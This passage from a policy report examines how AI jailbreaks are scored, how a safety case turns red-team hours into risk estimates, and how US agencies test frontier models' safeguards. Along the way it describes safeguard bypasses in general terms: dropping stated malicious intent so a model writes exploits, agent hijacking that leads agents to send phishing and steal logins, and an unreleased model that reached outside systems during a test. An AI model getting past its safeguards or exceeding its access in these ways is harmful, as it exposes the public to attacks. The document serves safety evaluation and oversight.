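The scale covers only cyber misuse, so the jailbreak journalists used to get an election influence plan from Claude Opus 4.6 would have no CJS level. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to create similar scales for other catastrophic risks.

Adapting the scale to biology would take more than changing the examples. A jailbreak that helps with only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, which is reasonable for most software flaws because repairing the flaw can end the danger. But one complete recipe for a dangerous pathogen could kill many people, so low breadth should reduce the severity rating much less. Ease of weaponization would also have to account for the laboratory work required, which skill with a language model cannot replace.

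### The scale's status in December 2026

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes its criteria as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft, and Anthropic belongs to the Forum, so the new system may be a revision of the draft. By early December it was still a proposal, and no government was known to have adopted either the system or the draft.

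An industry body is also an awkward owner for a scale that rates its members' products. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent group such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author helped found that project, so he or she has a stake in it. Still, a single scale would spare security teams from translating between ratings from different companies and regulators, as they had to with software flaws before CVSS.

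## A safety case that turns red-team effort into an estimate of risk

A severity score describes one known jailbreak, but whoever approves a model has to judge the harm from all the jailbreaks attackers might use, including those nobody has found yet. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could estimate this harm by measuring how much work it takes to get past the safeguards and asking how many attackers would do that much work.

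The estimate is presented as part of a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The easiest case to make for an AI model is that it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Once tests show that it is capable enough, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep people from using that ability.

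### The claims and the evidence

The developer starts by naming the outcome to prevent and setting a limit on it, such as a number of expected deaths per year. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the argument that the model stays under this limit depends on three claims:

- The model can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular route to harm, such as making a certain weapon.
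- As long as the safeguards and the developer's procedures stay in place, the help novices get along that route keeps the risk below the limit.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective.

Nearly all the measurement concerns the second claim, and the third is largely a promise. The first depends on experts' reading of the model's test results. If they overlook a second route, or a way for the model to help skilled teams, the numbers for novices don't measure that risk.

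This safety case applies the AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards. A developer that follows them sets requirements, describes its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans regular reassessments. The institute wants outsiders to gather or check some of this evidence and to review the developer's final argument that the safeguards are good enough. It also asks developers to list "maintenance safeguards" that keep the other safeguards effective over time, such as a program that retrains a classifier on new jailbreaks.

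These principles don't include a pass mark. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute asks which measurements developers should use and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, propose measuring the attacker's time.

### Measuring effort in hours

Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered. Testers then try to get answers from the protected model, and the developer records how many requests each tester has completed after each hour of work. One tester might get nothing for 20 hours, find a jailbreak, and complete 30 requests in the next two hours. Another might complete one request an hour from the start. Both finish with about the same number, but the first tester's jailbreak is much more dangerous to publish, because anyone who copies it skips the 20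 hours.

Each answer gets a score between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as the answer from a model without safeguards). Testers see their scores and can try again as often as every five minutes. A real novice gets no scores and might lose weeks by following a wrong answer. Testers may also choose the easiest requests, while a novice needs answers to particular ones. Both rules make the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is safer than making them look stronger.

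Testers whose accounts keep getting banned have less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty for each ban. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try. If a tester works for 26 hours and triggers four bans, and a new account takes six hours to get, the total is 50 hours. An assessor could use this method to account for the alarms that UK AISI set off while testing OpenAI's safeguards with bans turned off.

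The imagined developer retrains its safeguards on new jailbreaks every 24 hours, which also complicates the test. A tester who finds a jailbreak could complete the whole set of requests before the next retraining, but the experts in the example judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. The developer therefore also retrains the safeguards whenever a tester has completed three requests. If testers find too few jailbreaks to measure how well the retraining works, the developer can make several variations of one that succeeded and give each to a different tester.

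### How many attackers persist

A simplified example shows how hours become risk. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that would-be attackers differ in how long they will try to evade a model's safeguards before they give up, and that their patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 hours. The share who persist through *t* hours is then

exp(−*t*/20).

If evading the safeguards takes 5 hours, 78 percent of attackers persist. If it takes 50 hours, 8.2 percent do.

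The full model, which Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, also includes the attacker's other work, such as finding materials and doing experiments. It estimates the expected harm per year as

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend on the whole project, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that a project of length *t* succeeds. The integral averages the chance of success over attackers willing to spend different amounts of time.

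The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The difference between the two is the risk that the assistant adds, and the developer compares it with the limit. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for an unprotected assistant, evidently a misprint.)

Experts estimate most of these inputs, partly from tests of what the model can do. The red-team results enter through the success curve for the protected assistant, *p*ₛ, which the developer gets by shifting the curve for an unprotected one, *p*ᵤ:

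*p*ₛ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ᵤ(*r*/*Q*)

A novice makes *r* requests at a rate of *Q* per day and needs additional time, *E*(*r*), to evade the safeguards for all of them. Suppose a novice who makes two requests a day has a 10 percent chance of success after 120 requests, or 60 days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 40 days, the novice needs 100 days to reach the same 10 percent chance. Fewer people will work on something for 100 days than for 60, so fewer will succeed.

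The formula can overstate how much safeguards reduce risk. If evading them took 400 days, the formula would give a negative added risk, as if attackers were worse off with the protected assistant than with no assistant. But a sensible attacker would stop using the assistant. A developer can avoid this error by using the curve for a world without the assistant wherever that curve is higher.

### Why repair time affects readiness

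A public jailbreak can wipe out the hours of effort that testers measured before release. In the invented example, suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that takes 0.1 hours to use. While it works, 99.5 percent of attackers get through. If attackers arrive evenly over the year and the jailbreak works for *d* days, the share who get through during the year is

[(365 − *d*) × 8.2% + *d* × 99.5%] / 365.

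Suppose also that there are 100 would-be attackers a year, that each one who gets through becomes 1 percentage point more likely to carry out an attack, and that the developer has set a limit of 0.15 extra attacks a year.

| Days the jailbreak works | Share of attackers who get through | Expected extra attacks per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% | 0.08 | Yes |
| 10 | 10.7% | 0.11 | Yes |
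| 30 | 15.7% | 0.16 | No |
| 90 | 30.7% | 0.31 | No |

Each day adds a quarter of a percentage point to the risk, which reaches the limit after about 27 days. A developer that expects three such jailbreaks a year has nine days to deal with each. The nine days start when attackers can get the jailbreak, which may be long before the developer notices it. Sangfor's 16-hour repairs would fit easily into that time if someone noticed the jailbreak within a week, but Cisco's several weeks for a new detector would not.

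Another developer might have safeguards that are unbeatable until someone publishes a jailbreak, but take 90 days to repair them. An assessor who looked only at red-team results from before release would choose this second developer's product, even though 24.5 percent of attackers get through its safeguards over the year, compared with 10.7 percent for the first developer if it repairs the jailbreak in ten days.

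Clymer and colleagues allow one month for a repair, which would slightly exceed the limit in this example. They can allow this long because the projects they consider take a novice weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for only a few days is of limited use. They ran a simulation in which novices start projects at random times and all the safeguards fail on the same day. Novices who are partway through keep their progress and continue as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant. With the example's settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, which left ample time for the repair.

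The paper calls the one-month figure arbitrary and says a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The simulation also assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. If publicity doubled the number of attempts while the jailbreak worked, the invented example would reach its limit after 13 days instead of 27.

### Keeping the estimate current

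A developer that follows this safety case can't release a model whose estimated risk is above the limit, and it has to keep testing after release. Testers may spend months on one attack. They can also search social media, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. The developer buys any jailbreak whose price falls below what a novice might pay. A low price is itself a warning, because an attacker can then replace 50 hours of work with a small payment.

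After each test, the developer forecasts the risk one month ahead, assuming the worst case, in which the safeguards stop working entirely. If the forecast exceeds the limit, the developer has to improve the safeguards or restrict access before the risk gets that high. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise this response before release.

Restricting access to a model can be much quicker than fixing it. Anthropic cut off all Fable 5 users within five hours of the Commerce Department's letter, but it took more than two weeks to get its new safeguards accepted. A developer that is prepared to suspend a model can limit the damage from a jailbreak it can't fix. But suspending a model is costly, and a promise to do so is weak evidence unless someone other than the product team can order the suspension.

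### How far to trust the inputs

The hours of effort depend on who does the testing. Clymer and colleagues require testers who are, on average, more competent than novices. They would pay contractors a bonus for successful attacks, drop those who do much worse than the others, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company. These rules help to show how a novice working alone would do. But one gifted hobbyist who publishes a jailbreak reduces the effort every novice needs, so the testers also need to match the best person likely to publish. The gap between the two can be large, as when experts outside Anthropic's bounty beat a design that the bounty's participants could not. In the invented example, 61 percent of attackers would persist if the real effort were 10 hours instead of 50.

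Attackers' patience is even harder to measure, because researchers can't survey people who are planning a serious crime. If attackers gave up after 10 hours on average, 0.7 percent would persist through 50 hours, compared with 29 percent if the average were 40 hours. An estimate of 20 hours that could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction therefore leaves a 43-fold range in the share of attackers who persist.

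The estimate also depends on the shape of the distribution. With an exponential distribution, someone who has already spent 40 hours is no more likely to continue than someone who has just started, which isn't true of a committed extremist. If 5 percent of attackers never give up, raising the effort required from 50 to 200 hours would still leave slightly more than 5 percent of attackers, whereas the exponential formula gives one in 22,000. Those who remain may well be the most dangerous, and safeguards that only slow attackers down will not stop them.

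The number of attackers and the damage they would do are also uncertain, especially for rare disasters. If an attack would kill a million people, raising its estimated annual probability from one in a million to one in 10,000 raises the expected deaths from one per year to 100. A decade of observation would not show which estimate is right, because the attack would almost certainly not happen in that time under either. Experts can therefore disagree by a factor of 100 without any being obviously unreasonable.

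Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is usually better than none. They recommend cautious parameter values, up to a point, because a developer that is too cautious everywhere will raise false alarms and needlessly restrict useful products.

Some conclusions don't depend on the guesses. If evading the safeguards takes longer than the assistant would save, a rational attacker gains nothing by using it, however patient they are. In the invented example, a jailbreak that works for 90 days instead of 10 nearly triples the share of attackers who get through, regardless of how many attackers there are or how much damage they do. The risk model is more reliable for comparing two repair plans than for deciding whether either is safe enough.

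The authors also warn that this type of case is hard to make if an attacker needs only a few answers or if there are many routes to harm. Both are often true of cyberattacks. A single exploit may be enough to break into a company, and no set of test requests covers every kind of attack. The authors suggest testing the harmful tasks that most resemble innocent work, on the theory that an attacker who can't get help with those can't get help with the rest. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards with that kind of task, a request to fix some code.

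Developers can also lower the risk without making jailbreaks harder. For example, repairing flaws in hospitals' or power companies' software would reduce both the chance that an attack succeeds (*p*) and the damage it does (*D*). This works even against attackers who never give up.

### Thresholds in developers' current policies

A safety case of this type needs a numerical limit, which the leading developers' policies don't provide. The table summarises the biological and chemical standards in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the general standard in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. In the table, OpenAI's definition of a dangerous ability is taken from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies.

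| Developer | Ability that makes strong safeguards necessary | What the safeguards should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | The risk of severe harm is "sufficiently minimized" |
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | There is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
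| Meta | The model could contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario | The risk is no higher than from a model that could not |

Two careful assessors could apply any of these standards to the same test results and reach opposite decisions. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's misuse safeguards. In practice, the people who apply the standard decide what it means. OpenAI's internal review group makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk makes the decision.

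METR's comparison shows that Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds to numerical ones because they are flexible while understanding of these risks is still developing. xAI's policy relies heavily on numbers, but most are its models' scores on standard tests, which don't measure expected harm.

OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind counts harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. These baselines stay fixed as other models improve, unlike the one in the draft severity scale.

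Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, its policy has presented the "strong argument" standard as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard for known chemical and biological weapons, but doesn't guarantee it. The company argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It now publishes a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board, must both approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this honesty is better than promises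 a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

Anthropic also promises to keep its chemical and biological classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. An outsider could test that, but the standard is weak now that UK AISI has an automated attack on this kind of classifier. None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, although the policy's latest version took effect a week after Fable 5 returned.

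OpenAI is also changing its safety policy. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that new monitoring would add about 20 percent to computing costs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned training run of one type after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

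Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before developers continue such training runs. These documents would mainly cover what a model might do during training, not jailbreaks by customers. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a "north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

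A developer that can't defend a numerical limit on harm could still publish limits on what it can measure. For example, it might promise that skilled testers need at least 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and that no public jailbreak will keep working for more than ten days. Outsiders could check both promises without having to agree on how long attackers would keep trying.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes a similar approach, in which developers would report how easily testers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. They would report this separately for each way they offer the model, since customers with special access may face fewer filters than the public. Evaluators could then combine the results into "safeguard levels" for different attackers, so a product could pass against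 novices but fail against a well-funded team.

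## US government testing of frontier models

Leading developers mostly write their own safety standards and judge their own models against them. A government can test the same models without selling one itself. On June 2, 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 to organise government tests of the most capable, or "frontier", models. The tests measure how well a model can hack, but no public document shows that they also measure how well its safeguards prevent people from misusing that ability.

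### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary framework for developers.

The test is "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. CAISI, which had been testing models for the government, doesn't appear in the order. The agencies only had to consult its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on the design.

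Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered and, if it is, give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer's planned release "to other trusted partners", whereas Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) describes them simply as coming before release. Partners may get the model well before the public does, and the public version can have safeguards that theirs lacks, as Fable 5 did compared with Mythos 5. Officials who tested only the partners' version would learn what the model can do, but not whether the public version's filters withstand attack.

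Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can stay out of the framework without breaking any rule in the order. But this disclaimer covers only Section 3 and does not change other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Fable 5 off the market, so other developers may reasonably wonder how voluntary the framework is.

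The order also creates a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The order has no equivalent for flaws in the models' own safeguards.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official announced on August 3 that the government had finalized voluntary tests of the hacking capabilities of the most advanced American models (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results.

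On August 4, White House staff went through the finished framework with a group of companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the tests at the White House the week before. The group included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), and Axios' sources say staff from the chipmaker Nvidia took part. Companies that weren't invited didn't learn what the framework contained. Most developers of open-source models were left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). These developers can't prepare for rules that their largest competitors have already read.

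The White House had no plans to publish the framework, and the order doesn't require it to. Protect Democracy, a non-profit advocacy group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A few days later, the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) described the framework as "very partly" revealed.

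Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list the government had to supply describing the records it withheld.

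| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal communications |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

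The framework is only seven pages long, so it probably doesn't contain a detailed test procedure. The messages show that the government was clearing partners for early access to a covered model by June 25, five weeks before it finished the framework. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to named organisations.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

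### Capabilities, safeguards and re-tests

Suppose two models get the same score on the classified benchmark, but skilled testers need six hours to jailbreak the first and 300 hours to jailbreak the second. The scores would not show that a criminal could get at the first model's skills far more easily.

The order does not require any test of safeguards, before or after release. It also does not require re-testing a model when the developer changes its filters or when someone publishes a jailbreak. The agencies must "maintain" the benchmarking process, but they could update its tasks without re-testing models already on sale. The framework may go further than the order, but only the government and the companies that have seen the framework can check this.

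Government testers attack models' safeguards. CAISI hijacked ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and tested the repaired filters on Fable 5. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the government tested Fable's repair because of a crisis, and no public rule determines when it has to test a model's safeguards again. CAISI wrote in an article on hijacked AI agents that security evaluations need to "constantly evolve and adapt".

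### The DeepSeek study of September 2025

CAISI's published evaluations are the best public source on how the government tests safeguards. They focus on Chinese models because Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate those models and publish the results.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks. Thirteen measured performance, and the others covered subjects such as security and political censorship.

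CAISI tested jailbreaking by combining openly malicious requests with one common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of the requests, and the US models to 8 percent. CAISI calls R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the other two presumably did no better, including V3.1, the best performer overall.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which hostile instructions divert a model from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading US models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

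The gap between DeepSeek's 94 percent and the American models' 8 percent is too large to explain by chance. But the risk that a skilled attacker would defeat an American model could be higher than 8 percent, because developers can train their models to resist a common technique, and UK AISI had jailbroken every system it tested. The 94 percent also doesn't measure how useful DeepSeek's answers were, since a model can respond to a request and get the details wrong.

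In the announcement, Lutnick said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American AI, so it has an interest in this result, and independent confirmation would be valuable. Outsiders can download DeepSeek's models and attack them, but they can't repeat the study exactly because some of its benchmarks are private.

### The GLM-5.2 assessment of July 2026

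CAISI used a better jailbreak test in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 three weeks earlier as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

| | DeepSeek study | GLM-5.2 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Openly malicious | 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and a separate set on biology |
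| Jailbreaks | One common technique | For cyber requests, the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model |
| Measure | Share of requests the model responded to | Share of full answers, and the amount of relevant detail |
| US models compared | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 |
| Result for cyber requests with a jailbreak | Not reported separately | GLM-5.2 refused most requests |

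Choosing the best jailbreak for each model is more realistic, because attackers also keep the ones that work. Measuring how much relevant detail the answers contain identifies jailbreaks that get a model to answer but make the answer worse. For example, GLM-5.2's answers to cyber requests tended to contain less relevant detail with the best jailbreak than without one.

Testers can also overestimate an attack's success rate if they pick the best of many attacks and measure it on the same requests they used to pick it. Suppose 30 jailbreaks each have a 10 percent chance of succeeding on any request. If testers try them all on the same 30 requests, and the results are independent, the highest-scoring jailbreak will succeed on nearly seven requests on average, or about 22 percent. CAISI avoided this problem in its hijacking test by choosing attacks on one set of scenarios and measuring them on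 another. It doesn't describe doing the same for the cyber jailbreaks. If it didn't, the test would make models look more vulnerable than they are, so GLM-5.2's good result would still be valid.

Thirty requests is also a small sample. Even if a model refused all of them, its true rate of compliance with similar requests could be nearly 10 percent, by the formula for a count of zero. The jailbreaks were all public, so Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to resist them.

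GLM-5.2's safeguards did much worse when CAISI removed the malicious wording. In ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark, CAISI gave the model a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model had up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it could, and it never refused. Its safeguards evidently respond to a stated malicious purpose, which an attacker can leave out. An assessor who saw only the results for the 30 requests would have missed this. The weakness resembles the one Amazon's researchers reported in Fable 5.

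GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the US ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct.

For an open-weight model, these tests show only how easily someone can misuse it through prompts. People who download GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals by altering the weights, and Z.ai can't repair or recall their copies. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so the assessment didn't cover any filters that Z.ai's service may have.

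Open-weight models also affect how much a jailbreak of an American model matters. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on the full ExploitBench, compared with 38.1 for Opus 4.8, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It ran the US models without their outer filters to measure their full capability. A jailbreak of Opus 4.8 would therefore have given an attacker a real capability gain over GLM-5.2. The gain from such a jailbreak may already be smaller, since CAISI later scored the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 32 percent.

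In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimated that the best US models were about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If the gap stays the same and Chinese companies keep publishing their models' weights, even perfect safeguards on an American model would keep a given ability from attackers for only about eight months. Defenders could use that time to fix the flaws that a model with that ability can find.

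### The dispute over secrecy

Testers have good reasons to keep test questions secret. If the questions were public, developers could train their filters to block those attack prompts and do well on the test without making their models safer. Attackers could also look for methods that the testers hadn't tried.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 illustrate how public tests can mislead if a model has learned from the questions. Z.ai claims that the model's coding ability is roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 percent, a gap of about 12 points. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 41.7 and 60.7 percent, a gap of 19 points. The wider gap is what one would expect if GLM-5.2 had learned from the public questions, but it doesn't prove this, because the tests differ in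 other ways.

The names of trusted partners are also sensitive, because a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone who wanted to steal that access. The government's stated reason is that they come from confidential customer lists. More broadly, it claims that disclosing the records could cause "grave damage to national security".

Critics object that the public has to take the results on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration doesn't deserve blind trust, because it has retaliated against AI companies and used its regulatory power to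 make companies compete for favourable treatment. It also describes the executive branch as choosing which companies can release their products. The order's text does not go that far, but the fear is understandable after the withdrawal of Fable 5.

Both sides can be right because they are partly arguing about different information. CAISI keeps the questions in several of its tests private but publishes the number of requests, the models compared, the settings and the main results. The government could do the same with its classified benchmark. It could also say whether the framework includes a test of safeguards and what would trigger a re-test, without revealing any questions.

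It is harder to say whether the government should publish the threshold for a covered model, because a developer that knew the exact score might hold a model just below it, or try less hard to bring out the model's full ability during the test. But the government has refused to release any part of the seven pages. It is hard to believe that every sentence in them would help an attacker, especially as the order already describes the framework's purpose.

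CAISI's own reports may also have become harder to publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared afterwards, so the pause either ended or didn't apply to Chinese models. CAISI hasn't published its figures for Fable 5's repaired safeguards, so the US government has given the public more information about how Z.ai's safeguards perform than about how Anthropic's do.

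### What developers have promised

One of the few known arrangements for the period after release is a promise by a single developer, Anthropic. On June 30, when the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, the company promised to give the government early access to models and to report jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic has some incentive to keep these commitments because Lutnick reserved the right to require licences again if it breaks them.

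With rapid notice, officials would learn about jailbreaks found after their own tests, but someone has to decide which jailbreaks to report. Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor and didn't accept that Pliny's prompt was a real jailbreak. If the company reported only what it considered serious, officials might not hear about cases they would judge differently. Reporting every bypass of a wide safety margin could make the serious ones harder to spot. A cut-off based on a shared severity scale would help, provided that the developer also had to report cases it wasn't sure how to score.

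The developer can report only the jailbreaks it knows about, which may not include those that criminals such as Trim keep to themselves. The government would also need to try each reported technique on other companies' models, because the Inception jailbreak worked on several. CNAS has proposed that CAISI and the NSA routinely do this testing, but Executive Order 14409 doesn't assign it to anyone.

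## Approving a model for use inside government agencies

Each government agency decides which uses of language models to approve for its own work. Most of the rules come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The central document is OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It applies to civilian agencies and the Defense Department, but not to AI in national security systems. In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now, so the new name doesn't change which systems the rules cover.

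### Which uses need strict checks

The strictest rules cover only "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a person approves every decision. OMB presumes a long list of uses qualify, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, hiring, and decisions about benefits. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

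Whether a system needs the stricter checks depends largely on what an agency considers a "principal basis". Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list, but *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that the government's personnel agency thinks tools that support the evaluation of applicants probably don't need those checks. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 inventory, and another 110 that were presumed high-impact until officials ruled otherwise. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that in April 2026 the Energy Department moved two Microsoft Copilot products out of the high-impact category, which exempted them from the stricter checks.

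The category depends on the decisions a system informs, so it can be a poor guide to the harm an attacker could do. For example, a writing assistant may inform no important decisions, but if it can read a whole department's email and send messages, an attacker could still use a hostile document to make it leak that email.

### Who tests the system and who accepts the risk

Before a high-impact system is used, the agency must test it, plan how to reduce its risks, and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk. OMB wants agencies to place this decision at the lowest appropriate level, preferably with the person responsible for the results of the work. That person understands the work best but may also have the most to gain from the tool. The official must receive the reviewer's comments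 but doesn't have to follow them.

Agencies usually can't inspect a commercial model's code or training data. OMB lets them send prompts to the service and study the answers, or give test data to the vendor and get the results back. The second option is risky for jailbreak tests, because the vendor could train its model on the attacks. OMB encourages agencies to make sure vendors don't train on test data.

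OMB lists deliberate manipulation of AI as a source of risk but sets no maximum attack success rate. A single limit would hardly suit both a translation tool and a medical device. Without one, the official who signs the approval has to decide what rate is acceptable.

OMB's definition of AI risk leaves out the confidentiality of data entered into a model. Agencies have a separate process for authorising information systems, which the AI rules don't replace. A single hidden instruction could both falsify a summary and leak a file, so the people who run the AI review and the system authorisation should share their tests. Otherwise, each group could assume the other had checked for prompt injection.

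After approval, the agency has to keep testing the system where feasible and watch for changes in the system or its use. It must also reassess the system after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as an update to the system or its conditions of use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A newly published jailbreak can also make those evaluations misleading without any change to the system, but it's unclear whether OMB's definition covers that case.

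An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements. It must also have a plan to suspend a system that performs badly, and must permanently stop using that system if it can't properly reduce the risk.

### Waivers, pilots and missed deadlines

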